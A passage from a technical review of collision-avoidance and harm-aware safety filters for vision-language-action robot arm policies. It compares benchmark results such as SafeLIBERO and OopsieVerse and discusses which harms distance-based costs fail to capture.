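|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | The obstacle moves more than 1 mm | 68.9% | Not reported |
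| Agarwal and Raghunathan | The same | 69.3% | 49.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Visible overlap, or movement without recorded contact | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Any object outside the task moves more than 10 mm | 70.9% | 51.1% |

The results agree closely, given how much the scoring differs. They also suggest that misidentifying the obstacle was a minor problem. The last two teams took the obstacle's identity from the simulator, so it was always right, yet AEGIS did at most 4 points better than in the original test. Incomplete shapes and unprotected parts of the arm probably matter more.

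### Guarding the forearm and following the hazard

Agarwal and Raghunathan kept most of AEGIS but replaced its single arm ellipsoid with five. One covers the gripper, one the wrist and three the forearm, while the elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. Each ellipsoid adds a constraint to the same quadratic program. The policy commands only the motion of the gripper, so the filter has to estimate how the forearm will move. A seven-joint arm can produce the same gripper motion with many different joint motions, and the simulated controller doesn't always use the one the filter assumes.

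Their filter also follows a moving hazard. It picks a grid of pixels on the hazard at the start and tracks them from image to image using optical flow. Every fifth control step, or four times a second, it shifts the ellipsoid by the pixels' median movement. The ellipsoid keeps its original size and orientation, and the method assumes the hazard stays at the same height.

To test this, Agarwal and Raghunathan made the obstacles in SafeLIBERO scenes move at 5 cm per second in five of six conditions. In three of these, the obstacle moves 5, 15 or 30 cm and stops. In the other two, it circles or moves back and forth over 30 cm. In the sixth condition, it stands still. The table gives the average over all six, with 624 attempts per condition. OSCBF is an existing barrier filter that covers the arm with spheres and corrects the motor torques.

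| Filter | Collisions (1 mm rule) | Contact with the robot | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 53.85% | 62.93% | 29.35% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 31.86% | 65.17% | 41.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 23.61% | 62.55% | 44.90% |
| Five ellipsoids with tracking | 27.27% | 13.17% | 61.38% | 50.43% |

The new filter cut collisions by more than half without a significant change in task success. It also had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its lead in safe success could be due to chance. The comparison with OSCBF is weak evidence about torque control, because OSCBF's spheres don't reach the open fingertips. When Agarwal and Raghunathan gave OSCBF a larger shape around the hazard, its collision rate in the 30 cm condition fell from 31.7 to 25.8 percent, close to the new filter's 22.4 percent.

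Covering more of the arm reduced collisions with stationary hazards. With the same cameras, the collision rate was 31.31 percent when one ellipsoid protected only the end of the arm and 25.19 percent when five ellipsoids covered more of it. With exact knowledge of the hazard's shape and position, the rate fell from 21.94 to 14.44 percent. Even with perfect perception and five ellipsoids, about one attempt in seven involved a collision.

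Sometimes no command satisfies all five constraints. The filter then carries out the policy's original command, so it provides no protection in what may be the most dangerous moments. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead stops the arm, which is safer near a stationary object but doesn't help if the hazard is moving toward the arm. Zhen and colleagues let their filter break the constraints, but impose a heavy penalty to keep the violation as small as possible.

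Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried their filter on an SO-101, a small physical arm, while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It placed the object correctly in 11 attempts with the filter and 13 without. The difference in contacts is probably real, but the person carrying the hazard took a different path between attempts. Everything ran on a laptop, where the filter took about 2 milliseconds per command and the policy took 177 milliseconds for each group of ten actions.

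### A millimetre of movement counts as a collision

SafeLIBERO's scoring program reports a collision if the distances the obstacle has moved along the three axes ever total more than 1 mm. It doesn't record contact, and it doesn't distinguish between nudging a milk carton just past that threshold and knocking it off the table.

The contact column in the previous table shows that the robot touched the hazard in 82 percent of the unfiltered attempts that had a collision under the 1 mm rule, but in only 48 percent of such attempts with the five-ellipsoid filter. The filter reduced contacts by about 76 percent but 1 mm disturbances by only 58 percent. The four methods rank in the same order under both rules.

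Contact with the robot is also an incomplete measure, because a bottle held by the arm can knock over a glass that the robot itself never touches. The distance an object moves is probably a better guide to the damage. In the stationary tests, the hazard moved a median of 148 mm in unfiltered collisions and 33 mm in collisions that happened despite the five ellipsoids.

The simulator also introduces errors. Wilkinson and colleagues note that it calculates contact with simplified shapes that can be larger than the visible objects, so it can register contact across a visible gap. They discarded these cases where they could, which left 89 percent of the unfiltered policy's collisions but only 41 percent of those with their filter. If these cases aren't removed, a filter that keeps the arm close to objects without touching them will look worse than it is.

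### How accurately must the zone be placed?

Camera estimates of a hazard's position always contain some error. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's stationary tests, the centre of the fitted ellipsoid was typically 21 mm from the hazard's true centre. To test the effect of larger errors, they shifted only the ellipsoid in one test and moved only the hazard in another. The table gives the share of the filter's benefit that remained, where the benefit is the reduction in collisions compared with no filter.

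| Displacement | Ellipsoid shifted | Hazard moved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| 50 mm | 72.6% | 27.6% |

An error of 25 mm did little harm, presumably because the ellipsoids are larger than the objects they enclose. At 50 mm, the two tests gave very different results, even though the ellipsoid was equally far from the hazard in both. This may be because a hazard that moves can also end up in the arm's path, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause. For a glass that someone nudges by 5 cm, the more relevant figure is 27.6 percent.

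Tracking recovers much of this loss. When the hazard moved 30 cm, the collision rate was 46.0 percent without a filter, 30.3 percent with a frozen ellipsoid and 22.4 percent with optical-flow tracking. Exact knowledge of the hazard's shape and motion gave 18.4 percent. Updating the tracker once every 20 control steps worked about as well as updating it at every step, but protection began to weaken at 40 steps, or two seconds.

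Running the object detector again during the attempt didn't help. The software accepted a new detection only if it was within 5 cm of the last accepted position, to avoid switching to a different object. Once the hazard moved farther than that, the software rejected correct detections, and the collision rate was the same as with a frozen ellipsoid. For a stationary hazard, refitting the ellipsoid made things worse by 8.8 points because the estimated shape changed from image to image.

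Some filters need much more accurate positions. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested one that simulates the policy's next ten actions in a copy of the scene. If those actions would push an object more than 5 mm, press too hard or tilt a carried object too far, the filter tries 15 alternatives from the same policy and picks the one with the fewest violations. With exact positions, this raised the share of safe attempts on one set of LIBERO tasks by 11.5 percentage points. A typical position error of 3.2 mm removed 70 percent of that gain, and 34 percent of the gain on a set of longer tasks.

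The difference makes sense because a barrier filter only has to keep two oversized shapes apart, while Bolla's has to predict which of several similar motions will nudge an object. Bolla's filter can also detect excessive force and spills, which distance alone doesn't reveal. But it is still too slow for real use, taking 5 to 8 seconds whenever the policy's first choice looks unsafe.

### Finding the target inside the policy

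AEGIS keeps the arm away from one obstacle, but a kitchen table may hold a dozen objects the arm shouldn't touch. A filter that covers the whole table still has to exempt the object the arm is reaching for. That object changes during a task, for example from a bowl to the cabinet where the bowl belongs.

Park and colleagues get this information from the policy itself. VLA policies contain many attention heads, components that determine how much weight the network gives each part of the image. One head in π0.5 reliably gave the most weight to the object the arm was about to approach. At every step, the filter adds up this head's attention on each object over the last few images and divides it by the object's area in those images. It treats the object with the highest result as the target and all others as obstacles. If no result is clearly highest, it treats every object as an obstacle. Reading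 the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, much less than querying a separate vision-language model.

The baseline in the table is a filter that receives one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. The figures are averages over the four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks. In the tests with a moving obstacle, the obstacle travels for 1.5 seconds along a path chosen to interfere with the arm.

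| | No filter | Fixed obstacle | Attention-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, stationary obstacle | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
| Safe success, stationary obstacle | 15.8% | 59.4% | 56.8% |
| Collisions, moving obstacle | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| Safe success, moving obstacle | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, the attention-guided filter did slightly worse than the filter with exact information, which is a good result for a system that relies on cameras. With moving obstacles, the fixed zone was almost useless, and the attention-guided filter's collision rate was 44 points lower. Most of that advantage must come from tracking, since a filter with perfect information about the target would also have failed if it never updated the obstacle's position.

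A possible weakness is that the filter relies on the policy's own attention to identify the target. In 80 long attempts, the head's early attention to the target was a good predictor of success, and it was weaker in attempts that later failed. The filter may therefore be most likely to misidentify the target when the policy is already going wrong. The filter also protects only the end of the arm.

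### Protecting the whole arm and what it carries

Wilkinson and colleagues cover the entire arm and don't fit a shape to each obstacle. Their filter, VLPSA, divides the workspace into small cubes and marks the occupied ones. It then computes a safety function h that is zero on every obstacle surface and satisfies Poisson's equation in the free space between them:

$$\frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial x^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial y^2} + \frac{\partial^2 h}{\partial z^2} = f, \qquad f < 0$$

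The negative right-hand side makes h positive everywhere in free space. In a one-dimensional example with walls 20 cm apart and f = −0.1 per cm, the solution at x cm from the left wall is h = 0.05x(20 − x). This gives 0.95 at 1 cm, 3.75 at 5 cm and 5 in the middle. Ordinary clearance at the same points is 1, 5 and 10 cm. The slope of ordinary clearance jumps from +1 to −1 at the midpoint, which makes controllers chatter. The slope of h falls smoothly through zero there, but h is no longer a distance in centimetres.

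The filter applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points spread over the surface of the arm. It enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points so that nothing can slip between them. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points on that object's surface and protects it like another link. Computing a grid of 1 cm cubes takes 262 milliseconds, so VLPSA uses 3 cm cubes for most of the workspace and 1 cm cubes only around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds.

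| Filter | Collision-free | Task success | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS, but it finished fewer tasks, so its rate of safe success was about the same. Most of the reduction in collisions came from protecting the held object. The remaining collisions came from surfaces the cameras didn't capture, objects that slipped in the gripper, and errors in the simulated contacts. While a real Franka arm carried a banana, the filter kept both clear of clutter, a ball and a person's repeated interference. For these tests on the real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues describe individual runs but don't report a success rate.

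Zhen and colleagues reached 97.4 percent on a similar measure with WBAG, which fits a smooth polynomial distance field to each link, each obstacle and the held object. Their tests separate the effect of guarding more objects from the effect of guarding more of the arm. All the filters in the table use the same image-segmentation model to find objects.

| What the filter guards | Obstacles | Collision-free | Safe success |
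|---|---|---|---|
| End of the arm, as one ellipsoid | One | 72.9% | 55.6% |
| End of the arm, as one ellipsoid | All outside the task | 82.8% | 46.3% |
| End of the arm and held object | All outside the task | 68.4% | 47.0% |
| Whole arm | All outside the task | 77.5% | 46.3% |
| Whole arm and held object | All outside the task | 97.4% | 59.4% |

Guarding every object with a crude ellipsoid prevented more collisions but lowered safe success by 9 points, probably because the oversized shapes blocked free routes. Closely fitting shapes helped only when they covered both the whole arm and the held object. If either was left out, they protected less than the ellipsoid, whose extra volume partly made up for the gap.

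WBAG's results depend on the simulator supplying the identity of every object the arm was allowed to touch. Zhen and colleagues haven't yet tested WBAG on a real robot, which would have to identify those objects itself.

### Correcting actions before the policy finishes them

A filter that corrects only the next command can react late. π0.5 produces ten actions at a time, covering half a second of movement, and the later ones may show a collision coming. Cui and colleagues, who built LIBERO-Safety, apply the barrier condition to the whole group of actions at once. In one test on a real arm with this method, the gripper moved around a fragile bottle and reached its target.

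*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same lookahead to cut the movement short. Its filter predicts where the gripper and any held object will go, and carries out only the actions before the first one that would come too close to an obstacle. If the very first action would come too close, the arm retreats upward and away. The test used a version of π0.5 that had already been trained on the collision-free demonstrations from LIBERO-Safety. Without the filter, this policy still broke a safety constraint in 52.6 percent of 900 attempts. With the filter, the rate fell to 6.1 percent.

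*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) intervenes even earlier, while the policy is still generating its actions. The policy, π0.5, uses flow matching, which refines random numbers into a movement over ten rounds. After each round, the method adds up the planned steps to predict the gripper's path and checks each position against the obstacles. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the method makes the smallest change to the ten planned actions that restores enough clearance. The policy then continues refining the corrected actions, so it can adapt the rest of the movement to the detour.

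On SafeLIBERO, this gave 82.8 percent collision-free attempts and 81.6 percent task success. English and colleagues compare this with 77.9 and 68.1 percent for AEGIS, but the comparison favours their method because it gets the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS has to find them with cameras. Their method also seems to have had more time. AEGIS had at most 300 steps for each task in the Object group, and the new method took 306 on average, including 484 on one Level II task. The paper doesn't report how many attempts both succeeded and avoided collisions, although the two percentages imply at least 64 percent.

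### What does avoidance cost the task?

Overall task success can stay the same while the reasons for failure change completely. This table uses Agarwal and Raghunathan's results with five ellipsoids and stationary hazards.

| Outcome | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task finished, no collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task finished, with a collision | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task unfinished, no collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |
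| Task unfinished, with a collision | 38.5% | 16.5% |

Task success was 60 percent without the filter and 62 percent with it. But with the filter, the arm failed without a collision in more than a fifth of attempts, up from almost none. In about a third of the cases where the filter prevented a collision, the arm did not finish the task.

Hu and colleagues attribute many such failures to distribution shift, in which the policy encounters situations unlike those it trained on. For example, a filter might lift the gripper well above a carton, to a height that rarely occurs in the demonstrations. The policy may then move erratically and never return to the bowl. Long tasks offer more chances for this to happen, which fits the drop in success that Hu and colleagues found on those tasks. The filter from Park and colleagues also lowered success on long tasks, by 10 to 18 points depending on the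 level.

Another cause is that the policy has no information about the filter. VLPSA lowered task success in the Object group from 49.5 to 39.0 percent, partly because the arm, once off its path, repeatedly tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Even so, safe success in this group nearly doubled, from 20.8 to 38.2 percent.

In Bolla's tests, when the policy's first choice was unsafe, all 64 alternatives it suggested were also unsafe in about 43 percent of cases. Lifting the gripper, either straight up or away from the nearest object, recovered most of the safety gain but lowered success on long tasks by 7 points.

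*VLA-Stem* (2026) addresses distribution shift by adding a small second policy, trained in simulation to follow the VLA policy's intended movement while avoiding obstacles. The second policy also learns to recover after the arm has left the intended path. The method improved collision-free success around stationary and moving obstacles without lowering performance when there were none.

A planner can avoid the problem by choosing a safe route before the arm moves. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeHarness* that a filter can veto a bad movement but can't propose a better one. This slightly understates what barrier filters do, since they steer around obstacles, but these filters consider only the immediate movement. In SafeHarness, the language model GPT-6 Astra proposes a route as a series of points, and a separate program rejects any route that passes within 12 cm of the obstacle's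 side or 5 cm of its top. A VLA policy takes over only for the last 3 cm before the grasp.

This gave 91.9 percent collision-free attempts and 78.1 percent safe success on SafeLIBERO. The same language model without the route check reached only 18.8 percent, even though it was instructed not to touch the obstacle. The test used 10 attempts per scene instead of 50 and allowed up to 900 steps, at least 350 more than AEGIS had, so the lead over the filters is probably smaller than it looks. The approach also depends on the obstacle staying still long enough for the language model to plan around it.

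## Which harms can a distance cost not see?

Suppose an arm carries a full glass of water 20 cm above an open laptop. With a 5 cm margin, the distance cost is zero, and it stays at zero even if the water spills onto the keyboard. A distance cost can miss harm for five reasons. The hazard may be missing from the map, or the danger may come from a property that an object's shape doesn't reveal, such as heat. The harm may be an event, such as a spill. The arm may create the hazard during the task. Or the task may require the arm to enter the keep-out zone, as when it hands someone a cup.

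### Why more training does not help

Constrained reinforcement learning compares policies only by their average total reward J_R and their average total cost J_C. Without discounting, the cost is

$$J_C(\pi) = \sum_s N_\pi(s)\, c(s)$$

where N_π(s) is the average number of steps per attempt that policy π spends in state s. If c(s) is zero in a harmful state, that state adds nothing to the total, however often the arm visits it.

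Now take two policies that earn the same reward and spend the same time in every state with a positive cost, but only one of them spills water on the laptop. An algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier λ and a budget d maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

which has the same value for both policies, whatever λ and d are. More training steps or a stricter budget can't separate them.

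In practice the rewards usually differ, and the harmful policy often earns more. If every step carries a small penalty, the route over the laptop scores higher than the longer route around it. Neither route enters the margin, so even a budget of zero permits both, and longer training only makes the policy more likely to find the route over the laptop. *SafeDojo*, whose cost is a predicted probability of contact, counts an attempt as a safe success if it finishes the task without a collision cost, even if it spills something along the way.

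In *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to set a plate down on a counter, with a reward that rose as the plate neared its target. The arm learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to get it there, and almost no attempts left the plate undamaged. When they added a penalty for damage, over 80 percent of attempts left it undamaged. The original reward included no safety cost, but a distance cost would have had trouble preventing the drops, because the plate has to touch the counter whether the arm places it or drops it.

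The argument applies only to harm that is independent of the distance cost. An arm that knocks over a glass usually comes close to it first, so a distance cost prevents many of these accidents even though it doesn't measure breakage.

### Hazards missing from the map

Depth cameras often return no reading for glass, or a wrong one. In *Active Contact Engagement for Aerial Navigation in Unknown Environments with Glass* (2025), a drone's standard mapping software left a hole in the map where a glass door was, and the planner chose a route straight through it, which the researchers didn't let the drone fly. With their own system, the drone touched the suspected surface to confirm that it was there, then flew over it. Using touch to check for a wine glass is riskier, because the contact could knock it over or break it.

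Robot arms have the same problem. *Robo3R* (2026) compared a depth camera with a neural network that reconstructs the scene in 3D. The table shows how many attempts succeeded when a motion planner used each to avoid an obstacle.

| Obstacle | Depth camera | Robo3R |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Transparent or reflective | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Thin | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five attempts per case is very few, but the camera failed on the objects one would expect.

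Ding, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From Transparent Labware Segmentation to Collision Avoidance*, locate laboratory glassware without depth readings. Their software finds the outline of each piece in colour images taken by the arm's camera from several positions. The centre of each outline defines a line of sight, and the software estimates the object's position as the point closest to all these lines. It then puts a large cube around that point and plans the arm's path around the cube.

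The estimated positions were wrong by 38 mm on average and by 60.5 mm at worst. The arm still reached its goal without contact in 14 of 15 attempts, because the cubes were big enough to cover the error. But a beaker 8 cm wide and 8 cm tall needs a cube with 20 cm sides to allow for an error of 6 cm in any direction. That cube has about 16 times the volume of a tight-fitting one.

A visible object can also be missing from the cost because nobody named it. AEGIS, for example, puts a keep-out zone around only one obstacle, so a second glass on the same table gets none.

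### Properties that shape does not show

A hot pan has the same shape as a cold one. The cost curves described earlier depend only on clearance, so at 4 cm both pans get the same cost, and a steeper curve raises it equally for both.

OopsieVerse measures damage instead. It is an add-on for two robot simulators that gives each tracked object, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100. For mechanical damage, it splits the contact forces on an object into a part along the object's acceleration, F∥, which is large in a knock, and a part at right angles to it, F⊥, which is large in a squeeze. The health lost in one step is

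$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max\big(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\big)$$

where E is the load that the object can bear and Λ sets how quickly it breaks beyond that. People set all four parameters by hand for each object. A wine glass has α = 1, E = 15 and Λ = 100, so if the forces are in newtons, a knock of 16 newtons destroys it in a single step. A bag of flour has α = 0.1 and E = 150, and can take a knock of up to 1,500 newtons.

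The robot loses one point per step for every degree of heat above 40, and a laptop loses five points per step for every simulated water particle beyond the first 20.

Balaji and colleagues used the add-on to test GR00T, a VLA policy from NVIDIA, without extra training on the tasks. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
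| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
| Ignite wood | 60% | 0% | 8 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

Any damage disqualifies an attempt, which is strict, but the low health scores indicate that much of the damage was serious, at least by the simulator's approximate formulas. When the robot ignites wood, the expected danger is heat damage to the robot itself.

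Some dangers come from a pair of objects that are harmless separately, such as a cup of water carried over a laptop. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this kind of example in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* to argue that geometric constraints don't fully capture the hazards on a table. They keep a library of written safety rules, but say that no fixed library can cover every situation either.

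### Spills, slips and toppling stacks

*SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that has to move a coffee can onto a plate while the can is holding up a bottle. If the arm moves the can first, the bottle falls, yet the usual scoring records a success because the can reaches the plate. The arm has to grip the can, so the can isn't a hazard to keep away from. A keep-out zone around the bottle would penalise reaching for the can, but it would also penalise the safe solution, which is to pick up the bottle first and set it aside.

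Luo and colleagues built 97 simulated tasks like this, each with one safety condition, a tempting way to break it, and at least one safe way to finish. They ran four policies, including π0.5 and GR00T, 30 times on each task. The table groups the tasks by when the hazard should first change what the arm does.

| Hazard arises | Examples | Task success | Safe success | Unsafe share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
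| Before the target moves | Stacks, full containers | 30.5% | 3.8% | 87% |
| During the movement | Obstacles, heavy objects above fragile ones | 34.8% | 17.1% | 51% |
| After release | Unstable placement | 35.2% | 5.6% | 84% |

Distance is most relevant in the middle row, where the policies also did best. None of the policies used a distance cost, so the table can't show how well one would work, but it suggests that much of the harm would remain. The rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary tabletop, because every task was built around a hazard.

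Describing the hazard in the instruction lowered overall safe success from 9.8 to 5.9 percent, mainly because the policies finished fewer tasks. One such description was that the can was supporting the bottle and the bottle had to be moved first.

The arm can also move a hazard by pushing another object into it. If the arm slides a 30 cm tray into a glass, the gripper may never come within 30 cm of the glass. This probably explains some of the cases in the previous section where a hazard moved without the robot touching it.

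Simulators can detect many of these events with simple rules. *PACT* (2026) records a fall when an object drops freely by more than 5 cm, and a topple when an object outside the gripper tilts by more than 60 degrees. These rules miss some harms. For example, an open cup that tips by 50 degrees may spill its contents without counting as a topple.

### Hazards that the task creates

Keep-out zones usually describe the scene before the arm starts, but the arm's own actions can make a safe scene dangerous. In one case from *RedVLA* (2026), the arm was told to put a bowl on the stove but instead picked up a knife lying on the bowl's rim and carried it for the rest of the attempt. A zone around the knife's original position would no longer protect against it, because the knife had moved.

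Hygiene is harder to express as a distance. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) includes a rule requiring a gripper that has touched raw food to be sanitised before it touches a clean bowl. The same movement toward the bowl is fine before the gripper touches the food and harmful afterward, so the cost has to depend on what has already happened.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, show how to add that memory. One of their rules is that the arm must close a jar before lifting it:

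$$\neg\,\text{lifted} \;\; \mathbf{W} \;\; \text{closed}$$

The symbol W means "until, if ever", so an arm that never lifts the jar also satisfies the rule. Software turns the formula into a small state machine that starts in a waiting state. The machine moves to a satisfied state if the arm closes the jar, or permanently to a violated state if the arm lifts the jar while it is open. Training can use a cost c(s, q), where q is the machine's current state, that equals 1 when q is "violated", so two histories that end with the arm in the same position can have different costs.

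Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four policies on 8,000 demonstrations that all satisfied such rules, including rules against spilling, dropping and toppling. Among π0.5's attempts in which the arm touched a relevant object, the share that broke a rule fell from 54 to 21 percent. Depending on the policy, 6 to 21 percent of successful attempts after fine-tuning still broke a rule, and adding more of the same demonstrations didn't eliminate these violations. The policies were trained only to imitate the demonstrations, with no cost for violations, so it remains open whether a cost on the violated state would do better.

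Some hazards appear only after the arm has let go of an object, such as an orange rolling off a plate or a bottle tipping off a shelf. To catch these cases, Luo and colleagues hold the arm still and keep the simulation running for five seconds after the task succeeds. A cost that stops accumulating when the task ends would miss them.

### Tasks that require contact

A robot that hands over a cup has to let a person's fingers come within a few centimetres of its gripper, so a hard 5 cm limit makes the handover impossible. Removing the hand from the list of hazards allows the handover, but then nothing prevents the arm from hitting the hand as it approaches.

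*CoFreeVLA* (2026) describes a gate for a pair of robot arms that blocks an action when a network predicts a high risk of collision, then moves the arms apart. When the arms had to pour beans, the gate reduced collisions from 80 to 30 percent of attempts and raised success from 28 to 43 percent. When they had to pull the cap off a pen, which requires the arms to work close together, the gate intervened although nothing was wrong.

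Once contact is allowed, harm depends on force. A sponge wiping a counter has zero clearance whether the arm presses gently or hard enough to damage itself. In OopsieVerse, the robot can bear a steady load of 70, but at 90 it loses four points of health per step. One policy trained on a mixture of careful and careless demonstrations wiped the counter successfully in every attempt, but avoided significant damage in only 35 percent of them.

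### How often do collision-free runs still do harm?

The most direct test would be to score the same attempts for both collisions and damage, then count those with damage but no collision. No published study appears to report this count.

Huang and colleagues come closest to measuring which harms a distance cost misses. They monitored every attempt by seven policies for eight kinds of violation, only one of which is collision or bad contact. Collisions were the most common violation on a set of 50 simulated kitchen tasks, but the arm has far more chances to collide than to release an object badly. Per opportunity, unstable releases were about as likely as collisions. They published results for each kind of violation separately, so we can't tell how often an attempt had an unstable release but no collision.

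The other benchmarks can't provide the number either. Balaji and colleagues measure damage but don't report collisions separately, while Cui and colleagues test collision avoidance and dangerous instructions on different tasks. A fair count would also have to leave out attempts in which the arm did nothing. The policies that Peng and colleagues tested before fine-tuning seemed safe in 78 to 83 percent of attempts, but in at least half of those the arm never touched a relevant object.

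### When a larger margin helps

Training on damage directly, instead of using distance, can work well. In a simulated task with a cup of water and electrical hazards, a damage penalty raised the rate of safe success from 20 to 100 percent. Balaji and colleagues also trained policies only on demonstrations with little or no damage and ran them on a real arm in two tasks, pouring water near a laptop and shelving a box among fragile objects. Unsafe behaviour fell from 75 to 15 percent of attempts, with 20 attempts per method.

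But a damage cost, like a contact cost, gives no warning. The simulated wine glass is at full health at a load of 15 and destroyed at 16. A distance cost starts while the arm still has room to turn away. Distance is also easier to measure on a real robot, which has no health scores to read and often can't measure the forces on the objects around it.

A distance cost is also easier to check. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents a learned filter intended for failures that are hard to define as regions of space. The researchers first tested its accuracy on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle. They could calculate the right answer on a grid for that problem, but nobody has a comparable reference for spills.

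When the robot's geometric model includes the hazard, keeping a set distance from it can be very effective. Spalter, Roberts and Hiatt (2024), in *Towards Online Safety Corrections for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, trained a simulated arm to carry an object across a table, then added a block that was absent during training. The arm hit something in 32 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on where the block stood. With a controller that used the block's shape to keep the arm at least 1.5 cm away, the arm had no collisions and still finished the task in 83 to 100 percent of attempts.

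Widening the margin is the simplest response to an uncounted harm, but it helps with only some of the causes.

| Cause | Does a larger margin help? |
|---|---|
| Missing from the map | Yes, if the robot has detected the object but misjudged its position. An undetected object has no margin to widen. |
| Property that shape doesn't show | Yes, if someone has identified the dangerous object. Heat, for example, weakens with distance. |
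| Event | Sometimes. It makes the arm less likely to knock over a stack, but doesn't prevent a slipping grip or a spill from a tilted cup. |
| Created by the task | Only if the software updates the zones as the scene changes. |
| Contact required | No. It blocks more of the task. |

Designers can add a second cost, with its own budget, for the harms that a margin can't prevent. Balaji and colleagues show that their damage score fits the standard constrained problem, with the total health lost as the cost. An arm could then have one budget for coming close to things and a much stricter one for breaking them.

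## Can a robot work out its own keep-out zones?

A robot can infer some keep-out zones that nobody has marked, such as the space above a laptop when the arm is carrying water. The methods so far use language models, recordings of people, instructions given on the spot, or labelled images of past failures. Each can miss hazards and forbid harmless movements.

### Common sense as a barrier function

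Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, describe an early system for robot arms. Software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 depth images and labels each object in it. A language model, GPT-4o, then receives the name of the object in the gripper and the name of an object in the scene. For a cup of water and a laptop, it issues three constraints:

- Spatial: the cup must not be above the laptop.
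- Behavioural: the arm must approach the laptop with caution.
- Pose: the gripper must not rotate the cup.

To turn the spatial constraint into a zone, the software copies the laptop's points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits rounded shapes around both sets of points. These shapes define barrier functions, which the filter enforces as it does collision limits. Caution lowers the permitted approach speed, in one demonstration to a quarter of the usual value. The pose constraint is only a penalty, so the filter can still tilt the cup if the other constraints require it.

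In the main test, a person steered a real Franka arm five times for each of eight combinations of scene and held object. The table covers five of these combinations and shows the share of time in which the arm broke at least one constraint.

| Held object | Scene | No filter | Collision filter only | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of water | Laptop, books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Laptop, books | 65% | 51% | 0% |
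| Lit candle | Balloons, paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |
| Dry sponge | Books | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros show that the filter enforced the constraints the language model had issued, but not whether the model had missed any. Brunke and colleagues tested that separately, on more than 50 constraints with known answers. When they asked about one constraint at a time, the model found 99 percent of the real ones, and 60 percent of those it issued were right. At these rates, for every 100 real constraints the model would issue about 165, of which 66 would be needless. Asking for all the constraints at once lowered the two percentages to 78 and 29. The team reworded the questions until the results were good enough, so accuracy in a new kitchen may be lower.

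The filter didn't slow people down in a small user study, where they moved bottles 132 times an hour with it and 120 times without it. In a real kitchen, it also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove. Only the arm and what it held moved in these scenes.

Later systems use language models more narrowly or at a different stage. AEGIS, the filter by Hu and colleagues, uses one only to name a single obstacle. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) uses one to adjust how cautious a barrier is. With the obstacle's geometry held fixed, the navigating robot stayed 0.405 m farther from a person than from a harmless object. The model takes about 0.16 seconds to respond, nearly ten control steps, so it runs in parallel with the control loop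 to avoid delaying it.

Wu and colleagues apply safety rules to the robot's plan instead of its motion, so the rules can add steps as well as forbid things. In one test, the robot put a pair of scissors away before it picked up a roll of tape beside them. However, on 150 unfamiliar combinations of task and scene, the model that selects the rules found only 37 percent of those that applied, and only 40 percent of its choices were right. A second model then checks whether each plan should pass or fail, and it was correct in 90 to 98 percent of cases, depending on which model was used for the check.

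### A risk field that a shelf can block

The zone that Brunke and colleagues put above a laptop extends straight up through anything in the way. If the laptop is under a shelf, the arm still can't carry water over the shelf. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) addresses this with a cost that depends on what lies between the two objects.

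The software divides the workspace into small cubes and calculates a cost for holding the object in each free cube. For each pairing of a held object with an object in the scene, a language model supplies six weights between 0 and 1, one for each direction along the three axes. It also supplies a decay scale σ, typically 3 to 20 cm on a tabletop, which sets how far the risk spreads. For water held near a laptop, the upward weight is almost 1.

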